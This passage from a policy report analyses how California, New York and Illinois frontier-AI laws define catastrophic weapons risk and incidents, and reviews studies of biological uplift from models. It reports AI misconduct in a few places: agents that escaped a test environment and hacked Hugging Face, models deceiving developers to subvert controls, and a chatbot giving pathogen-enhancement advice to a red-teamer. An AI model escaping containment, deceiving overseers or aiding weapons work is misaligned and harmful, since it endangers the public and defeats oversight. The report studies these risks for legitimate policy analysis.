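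The order did not stop anyone from releasing a model. President Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The state laws still use the 10^26 figure, but not the lower figure for biological models.

### SB 1047: from hazardous capability to critical harm

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the March version, which also started from what a model could do. It applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform about as well. A covered model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The first of these harms was the creation or use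 of a CBRN weapon in a way that caused mass casualties.

California's earlier draft came closer to a scientific test of uplift than any of its later ones. It measured uplift against a world without covered models, so a company could not defend its model by pointing out that a rival's large model already gave the same help.

The March draft also required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after outside experts had modified it. Developers had to certify their answer under penalty of perjury. Those that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to adopt safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down. This standard is difficult to meet because no experiment can show that every future modification will be harmless.

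By June the bill no longer used the concept of hazardous capability, and its duties depended directly on "critical harm". It also no longer exempted models that developers had judged safe in advance (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). On 15 August, in response to industry advice, Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and a proposed state enforcement division (Bustamante, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, 2024). The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

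The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, defined "critical harm" to include the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". The bill did not define "mass casualties", so it was unclear how many victims it required or whether injured survivors would count. The parts on cyberattacks and on AI acting with little human supervision could also be met by at least $500 million of damage, but the weapons part could not. A radiological device that made a port unusable without hurting anyone could have qualified only under a catch-all for other grave harms of "comparable severity".

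The harm also had to be "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model. "Enabled" matters most for weapons, because a person rather than the model would normally build and release the weapon. The June version had "causing or enabling". Adding "materially" would probably have excluded trivial help, such as correcting the grammar in a plotter's notes, but it is less clear whether it would have excluded help that saved a competent plotter two months of reading.

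The final bill replaced the March comparison with an exclusion for information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. This wording would have helped a regulator, because the state could argue that an ordinary person had no reasonable access to a method published only in a specialist journal that few people could find or follow. SB 53 refers to information in "substantially similar form" and doesn't mention an ordinary person. But SB 1047 treated a small AI model as a public source, while SB 53 disregards anything available only from another foundation model.

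### The ban on unreasonable risk

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of this and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

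These duties set a standard of conduct. In June the bill had required a safety plan to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed too great a risk, which sounds close to guaranteeing the result. The final version required only "reasonable care", as negligence law does. A court could consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk and how its safety plan compared with those of similar companies. Thorough testing would therefore have helped a company defend itself, which partly addresses the concern that liability discourages developers from looking for risks.

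The state attorney general could have sought court orders and damages. If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the company would also have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

Companies would also have had to report some near misses, within 72 hours, if an incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm through, for example, unauthorised use of the model. Unlike SB 53, the bill would therefore probably have covered a plot that police stopped before anyone was hurt.

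The Assembly committee rejected the claim that the bill amounted to licensing and said it would prohibit use only in "extreme cases". Developers would indeed not have needed a permit, but they would have had to judge what risk was unreasonable, knowing that the attorney general might later disagree in court.

### The veto and the replies

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he had three main objections:

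- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". It could therefore give the public a false sense of security.
- It ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large system.
- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

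The objection about smaller models has some merit for biology. The federal order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. But that omission is a reason to cover small models too, and it doesn't obviously justify leaving large ones unregulated. Newsom later signed SB 53, which also lacks a lower threshold for biological models.

Newsom's point about high-risk settings makes more sense for hospitals or hiring than for weapons, because someone planning an attack would probably ask an ordinary chatbot at home. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that it is a mistake to let companies develop dangerous systems and then restrict what people may do with them, because nobody can enforce those restrictions on users.

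Senator Scott Wiener complained that Governor Newsom's criticisms conflicted, because he had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said Newsom's office should have raised its concerns while the bill could still be changed. He also argued that the companies' voluntary safety commitments were unenforceable.

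Supporters of the veto mostly talked about innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) said the bill would have put the state's position as the global centre of AI at "tremendous risk". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, thanked Newsom for enabling small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than big technology companies, to dominate. Yet the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small companies or universities can afford. A better version of her argument is that small companies often build on models that large ones release openly, and a ban on risky releases might have made such models scarcer.

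### New York's first RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, keeping SB 1047's basic design but clarifying some of its vaguest wording. TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025) describes "critical harm" in this version as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon or by acting criminally without meaningful human intervention. The contaminated port, which SB 1047's weapons provision would not have covered, now qualified if the damage reached $1 billion.

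The Act still prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also treated a smaller model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million "distilling" it, which means training it to copy a larger model's abilities. This rule would not have covered a specialised protein model trained from scratch.

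The most important addition for weapons was a clause on intervening human actors. If a person inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them. The developer must also have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols.

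Almost every biological attack that uses a chatbot would involve an intervening human, so the clause would have applied to nearly all the cases that worried legislators. The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. A developer could have argued that it foresaw a small chance of an attack by one of its millions of users, but that an attack was never a *probable* consequence of releasing the model. If a court had accepted this, the weapons part of the definition would rarely have applied to misuse, however good the model's advice. A court might instead have focused on whether the developer had received warnings about this kind of misuse, which would have given the clause more effect. The third condition would have made the quality of the safeguards central to any dispute, much as negligence law does.

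Courts will probably never interpret the clause as part of that definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite much of it, and an amending bill followed on 6 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the planned changes as largely aligning New York with SB 53. The amended law replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk".

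### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. According to *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the final report found that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks from novices had grown even since March, and it cited "concerning capability jumps" in the companies' own reporting.

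The group endorsed no particular bill, but Wiener built SB 53 around the group's "trust, but verify" approach, which relies on disclosure and outside assessment. SB 53's requirements for developers were much lighter than SB 1047's, even though the evidence on weapons had become more worrying since the veto.

Suppose a developer concludes from its tests that a new model could bring a determined biology student much closer to a weapon capable of killing thousands, and that the model's safeguards are easy to get around. SB 1047 would probably have prohibited the release until the developer reduced the risk. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, the developer could release the model but had to publish its reasons for doing so despite a catastrophic risk. The September draft replaced that requirement with one for summaries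 of the risk assessments and their results. The developer also had to follow its own published framework, so the release could still break the law if the framework ruled it out, though a developer with a vaguer framework would have more freedom.

The definition of the harm changed considerably between these two drafts:

| Part of the definition | July 2025 | September 2025 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
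| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | Broader |
| How harm adds up | Across one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Within one incident | Narrower |
| The model's part in it | A "dangerous capability", such as the capacity to give expert-level weapons assistance | The model "providing" that assistance | Narrower |
| Information already public | No exclusion | Excluded if available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model | Narrower |
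| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss, ignoring falls in the value of shares | Narrower |

Most of these changes were concessions to the bill's opponents. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the amendments that had narrowed the bill, including those that removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't include the lower casualty figure because that change broadened the bill. The committee had little time to examine the changes. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained at the hearing that the bill had returned because it had been substantially amended since July, and she allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*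 (2025).

Halving the casualty figure probably matters less than it appears to. Anyone who thinks an engineered epidemic is possible will expect far more than 100 victims, and nobody can predict the toll of a hypothetical attack accurately enough to distinguish 60 from 110. The figure matters more for chemical attacks, which are usually confined to one place. For those attacks, removing the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" could matter more than lowering the number. If a poisoner used a chatbot's advice to injure 30 people in each of four cities, the attacks would have counted as one scheme with 120 victims under the July draft. Under the September wording, a company could argue that they were four separate incidents, each below the threshold.

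The September draft completed the move away from a capability-based definition by changing how it describes the model's part in the harm. Under the July draft, a developer could compare a test result directly with the definition of a dangerous capability. The September draft no longer defines dangerous capability separately, and it counts expert-level assistance only as part of a possible mass-casualty or billion-dollar incident. Developers still need capability tests for the frameworks they publish, but to decide whether a test result meets the legal definition, they now also have to predict who would use the help and how many people would be hurt.

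## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws say?

The definition that California's legislators settled on in September 2025 now appears, almost word for word, in the laws of New York and Illinois. Counsel Stack reproduces the codified text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property losses of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

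- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

### Reading the definition

A company can create a catastrophic risk with a model it never releases. "Storage" probably covers weights on the company's own servers, which a thief might copy, and "use" covers work inside the company.

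The casualty threshold is 51 people. Deaths and serious injuries are most naturally read as counting together, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would be enough. "Serious injury" is not defined. California's Penal Code defines "serious bodily injury" for battery as a serious impairment of physical condition, but its examples, such as broken bones and loss of consciousness, describe injuries from a fight better than the effects of an infection. Suppose someone contaminates restaurant food and 700 people fall ill, 45 of them badly enough to be hospitalized. The toll would reach the threshold only if a court also counted some of the illnesses that didn't require hospitalization.

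An attack that hurts nobody can still qualify if it does enough property damage. Livestock are property, and the federal crime of biological weapons covers agents that harm animals and plants as well as people. An engineered cattle disease could meet the definition if it destroyed more than $1 billion worth of animals. "Property" includes intangible property, but falls in share values don't count. Lost wages and lost trade probably don't count either, since neither is damage to property in the usual sense. Most of the economic cost of an epidemic would therefore fall outside the definition, though the epidemic would normally cause enough deaths to qualify anyway.

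The phrase "single incident" in SB 53 is ambiguous. The statute refers to a single incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and in the weapons clause the model's act is giving assistance. The incident could therefore be the attack or the episode of assistance that made it possible. If it is the assistance, one long series of chats that led to several releases is still one incident. The legislature removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft, which suggests that it wanted something narrower. However, courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the state.

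The weapons clause covers only help with "creation or release". The federal biological weapons crime also lists acquiring, stockpiling and transferring, and President Biden's order included help with acquiring a weapon. If a model helped someone steal a finished weapon, its developer could argue that theft is neither creation nor release. The state would reply that nobody can release a weapon without first obtaining one. The clause also seems written for cases where a model helps somebody. If an AI agent carried out a biological attack by itself, the clause on unsupervised conduct would fit better, because the attack would be murder or assault if a human had done it.

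The definition has three exclusions. One covers public information. Another covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a government biodefence laboratory's own work with a model would not count. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

That last exclusion adds little to a definition that already requires a material contribution, but it covers a realistic case in which someone uses a chatbot alongside a biological design tool and the design tool supplies the decisive help. The chatbot's developer could then rely on the exclusion, and the tool's developer would probably be outside the law because the tool is not a foundation model.

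### What counts as a weapon?

SB 53 does not define any of its four types of weapon, so a California court would have to look elsewhere. It could rely on ordinary meaning, as Chief Justice Roberts did in *Bond*, or borrow from the state's definition of a weapon of mass destruction in section 11417 of the Penal Code or from the federal weapons crimes.

These sources would lead to the same result for most attacks that could kill 50 people. They might lead to different results if a saboteur damaged a storage tank so that toxic gas drifted over nearby houses. Section 11417 covers the knowing release of an industrial chemical to cause harm, but an ordinary speaker might call this sabotage rather than an attack with a chemical weapon. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally favours the wider reading. A New York court could also draw on the definitions of chemical and biological weapons in that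 state's Penal Law, so identical words in the AI laws could have slightly different meanings.

Large developers will answer the question before any court does, because they have to decide which weapons to test for. Their published frameworks will show what they chose.

### The duties that follow

The full text in AGORA sets out the duties that follow from the definition. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The most important for weapons are the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, how these affect decisions to release a model, and the use of outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. A company that relaxed its threshold for biological weapons would therefore have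 to explain why publicly.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies already publish with their models.

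Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Redactions are easiest to justify for weapons tests, because an account of exactly what a model helped with could help an attacker. A reader may therefore learn only that the company ran tests and found the results acceptable.

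The public sees even less about the risks from models that companies use internally. Large developers assess these risks and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), late amendments removed the assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential.

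Frontier developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the same office:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

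A developer ordinarily has 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of these incidents if they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. This part of SB 53 refers to foundation models, while the rest refers to frontier models, so it also protects employees of a frontier developer who report concerns about one of its smaller models. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing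 evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a $1 million fine would be at most 0.2% of a liable company's annual revenue. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to.

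None of these duties requires a particular level of safety. The legislature says in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but no operative section requires it. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* describes SB 53 as requiring large developers to "simply develop and commit to their own plan". A company could publish a weapons threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it and still comply.

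The penalties also give companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so committing to stop a release after a bad test result creates a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. But companies also have reasons to promise more, including their reputation and the chance that a weak framework will later help a plaintiff in a negligence case.

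### New York and Illinois

New York's law defines catastrophic risk using a casualty threshold of "more than fifty people". This wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals the article that the legislature passed in 2025 and replaces it with a new one. An alert by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, also gives the threshold as more than fifty. TechRepublic reported it as 100 or more, a figure that comes from the repealed article.

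AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) dates Governor Hochul's signature on the amendments to 27 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates the Illinois signing to 6 July. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. They differ mainly in the following ways:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
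| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | No territorial limit in the definitions | Those developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, with an exemption for academic research by its accredited universities | No territorial limit in the definitions |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
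| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of running costs | Every year, plus a fee |
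| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First public summary of incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | Due 1 January 2029 |

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "a de facto national compliance standard", because companies will offer their most advanced models in all three states. A developer can probably write one weapons assessment for all three laws.

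New York requires slightly more detail in a framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas California and Illinois require it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. A large developer also may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not weapons. The new office's power to make rules may matter more, because the office can consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

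The amended Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for a harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as an effort to "dampen the sting of liability". In a weapons case, the developer could always point to the attacker. Unlike the earlier RAISE Act's clause on intervening human actors, the new wording only lets the developer make the argument and sets no test for whether it succeeds.

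Illinois requires the most verification of the three states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check each year whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosures. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, though it may redact parts of it. If a developer promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons and skipped one, the auditor should find out. But if the developer set a weak threshold and applied it faithfully, the auditor would have to report compliance.

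### Testing the numbers

A company assessing risk before an attack has to forecast whether more than 50 people could be hurt, while incident reporting afterward depends on what happened. Three invented cases show the difference. In each, a frontier model gives expert, decisive help that the user could not have found elsewhere.

A poisoner might, with a model's help, release a chemical on a train and seriously injure 40 people. The developer has to report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it would argue that no such risk materialised, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 casualties. The state could reply that the model had created a risk to hundreds of people and that luck kept the toll down. The developer's reading fits the words better, even though the law is to be construed liberally. But the developer could hardly ignore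 the attack in its next risk assessment, since someone who injured 40 people might easily have injured 60.

Suppose the poisoner strikes twice, in two cities a week apart, and seriously injures 30 people each time. If each attack is an incident, neither reaches the threshold. If the incident is the model's assistance, and the poisoner used the same advice both times, the total is 60 and the developer must report it. The developer would probably win a dispute over which reading applies, because the legislature deleted the wording that plainly covered a series of attacks. This result is odd because repeated small attacks with one method are among the clearest signs that a model's help works.

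In the remaining case, the police arrest a plotter the day before he planned to release a pathogen. Because no harm has occurred, the developer does not face the 24-hour deadline either, which applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. The gap is partly deliberate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's list of the September amendments includes one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

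Other parts of the laws could still reveal the foiled plot. An employee who managed these risks and saw the plotter's chats could report them to the attorney general in California or Illinois, but a contractor could not rely on SB 53, because the September amendments removed contractors from its protection. The company could not keep claiming publicly that nobody had used its model to plan a biological attack, since all three laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's new office might also use its rule-making power to require reports of near misses, but it has not yet had the chance.

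### Enforcement so far

By late November 2026, no enforcement action or incident report under the weapons clause had become public in California, the only one of the three states whose law was in force. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first official summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated, so it may give the number of incidents without showing whether any involved weapons.

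The main test of SB 53's reporting rules so far was a cyberattack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold. This fits the text, which requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company would not have to report a foiled weapons plot for the same reason.

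California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) explains that this law is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants an injunction, an order to remedy the alleged nuisance, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested his allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

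Neither ground requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so an attorney general could use either one after a small attack or a near miss that SB 53 does not cover. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 might also support a claim under it, perhaps even against a frontier developer too small to face SB 53's own penalties.

An accusation from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, comes closer to SB 53's main duties. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI released its new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control. No authority has ruled on the claim. The same argument would apply to a company that promised to publish an assessment of biological weapons risk and didn't, and the attorney general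 could act without any attack, plot or injury. Attorney General Bonta's office is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### Do the laws ask too little?

Several critics think SB 53 is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so the state must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that objection, since it came from an outside group and reached the public through a magazine. Americans for Responsible Innovation also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as admitting that it "does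 a little, not enough".

The criticism grew after the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Wiener told Pho's newspaper that Newsom had made a mistake in rejecting the stronger SB 1047. OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called on AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. They expected AI to advance faster than "the current speed of government action" (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). The legislators behind all three laws evidently don't regard them as sufficient, since they want a voluntary pact as well.

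One argument for disclosure is that it is the right policy for now. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms", since there are no agreed standards yet for dangerous behaviour by AI. This argument is more persuasive for risks that first appear as small accidents than for biological weapons, where the first clear demonstration of the risk could be an epidemic.

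*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more cautious version. It argues that early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones may leave people unprotected, and it presents SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. It calls the law a "critical first step" but says California should strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The paper's view carries weight because it examines the law's implementation in detail, but it is not a neutral assessment. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group that designed the approach and has since joined Anthropic.

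The other argument is that disclosure was all the legislatures could get. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener says that SB 1047 failed because of the industry's objections and that SB 53 dropped its audits, which he thought might return under California's next governor. In New York, Hochul similarly was reported to have threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores negotiated a compromise that kept several of the act's provisions but cut the penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

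This argument explains the absence of a ban on dangerous releases better than it explains the absence of audits. Illinois enacted annual audits nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, so some legislatures and governors were willing to accept them. But Newsom vetoed the ban in California, and New York's governor signed that state's bill only after the legislature had agreed to remove the ban.

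## How is biological uplift measured, and what have the studies found?

The state laws let large developers choose how to test for weapons risk. For biological weapons, developers and outside researchers mostly use four methods: quizzing the model, asking experts to probe it, comparing the plans people write with and without it, and comparing what people achieve in a laboratory with and without it. Laboratory trials come closest to the harm that legislators worry about, but they are slow and rare, so most of the evidence comes from the other methods.

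AI models outscore specialists on written tests, but in the one large laboratory trial, people who could use the models were no more likely to reach the main goal than people with only the internet.

### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. It has 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. About three dozen leading experts each took portions of the test and averaged 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help, roughly the same as teams of top virologists.

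Troubleshooting is hard to learn from a textbook, so these scores are good evidence that models have knowledge that once required a specialist. They are weaker evidence of uplift because the test has no baseline. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a report on one company's model, treats it as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge" rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Beam's developers ran only the questions without images, so their score isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

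Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, added people to this kind of test. Novices worked through eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use language models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

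The multiple is less dramatic given the underlying scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts them at about 5% without models and 17% with them. Their ratio is 3.4, so the published multiple probably includes a statistical adjustment. The novices also made poor use of the models. On the virology test they scored 28% with a model's help, according to the Hindustan Times, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Safeguards did little to hinder them, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve both research and weapons.

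All of these problems could be solved at a desk. *ABC-Bench* (2026) goes further by testing models as agents that use software to carry out multi-step biology tasks. The leading models matched or beat human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for joining pieces of DNA and ran them successfully on a laboratory robot. If robots can do the handling, an attacker needs less manual skill, although one successful procedure is a long way from a weapon. The scores exclude questions that the models refused to answer, so they measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

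### Expert red-teaming

In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who red-team models for AI companies described their results to the New York Times, in interviews summarised by SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot explained how to make a pathogen harder to treat and gave further steps in a hypothetical attack, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." The company added safeguards after his test, but he thought them insufficient.

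Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Red-teaming can't settle that disagreement because, like the MIT classroom exercise, it has no control group.

An expert also knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so an expert's session may overstate what a beginner would get. Relman's experience weakens this objection somewhat, since a model that gives the next step without being asked is useful to people who don't know what the next step is.

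### Trials of written plans

Researchers measure uplift in controlled trials by randomly assigning people to plan an attack with a model or with the internet alone. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had help. Early trials found little uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a 2024 trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND trial from the same period also found no significant difference. Both trials tested models that are now long out of date.

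In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group used a version of Claude without its safeguards. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can change the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no comparable trial for any of the other six companies it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

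The largest planning trial so far comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans from 527 non-experts across all four types of weapon, 139 of them for biological weapons. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Each worked from a profile of a fictional lone attacker who had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

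One of the three groups of participants planned with the internet alone, and another planned with an unreleased model from the start. The third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model's help on the second. This let the researchers measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one.

Amazon's researchers set their test for "material" uplift before they looked at the results. The model had to produce a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, such as accuracy or likelihood of success. It had to do so for both new and revised plans.

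Only the radiological plans passed. The model gave no material uplift for biological weapons, and less than for any other type. Graders still rated its instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases, so a model can evidently give expert-level instruction without much improving its students' plans. Graders gave the biological plans made with the model's help an average chance of only 2.6% of causing mass casualties, taking the lower of two panels' estimates.

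This is better evidence than the early trials because the study was larger and the researchers fixed the rules in advance. But the rules were so demanding that a model could greatly improve new plans, do nothing for revised ones, and not count as providing material uplift. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore does not rule out some uplift. The grades are also predictions, since nobody carried out a plan. And Amazon was judging its own model, though it did publish an unwelcome result for radiological weapons. It then added safeguards, and says a repeat test found the model below the threshold.

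### The laboratory trial

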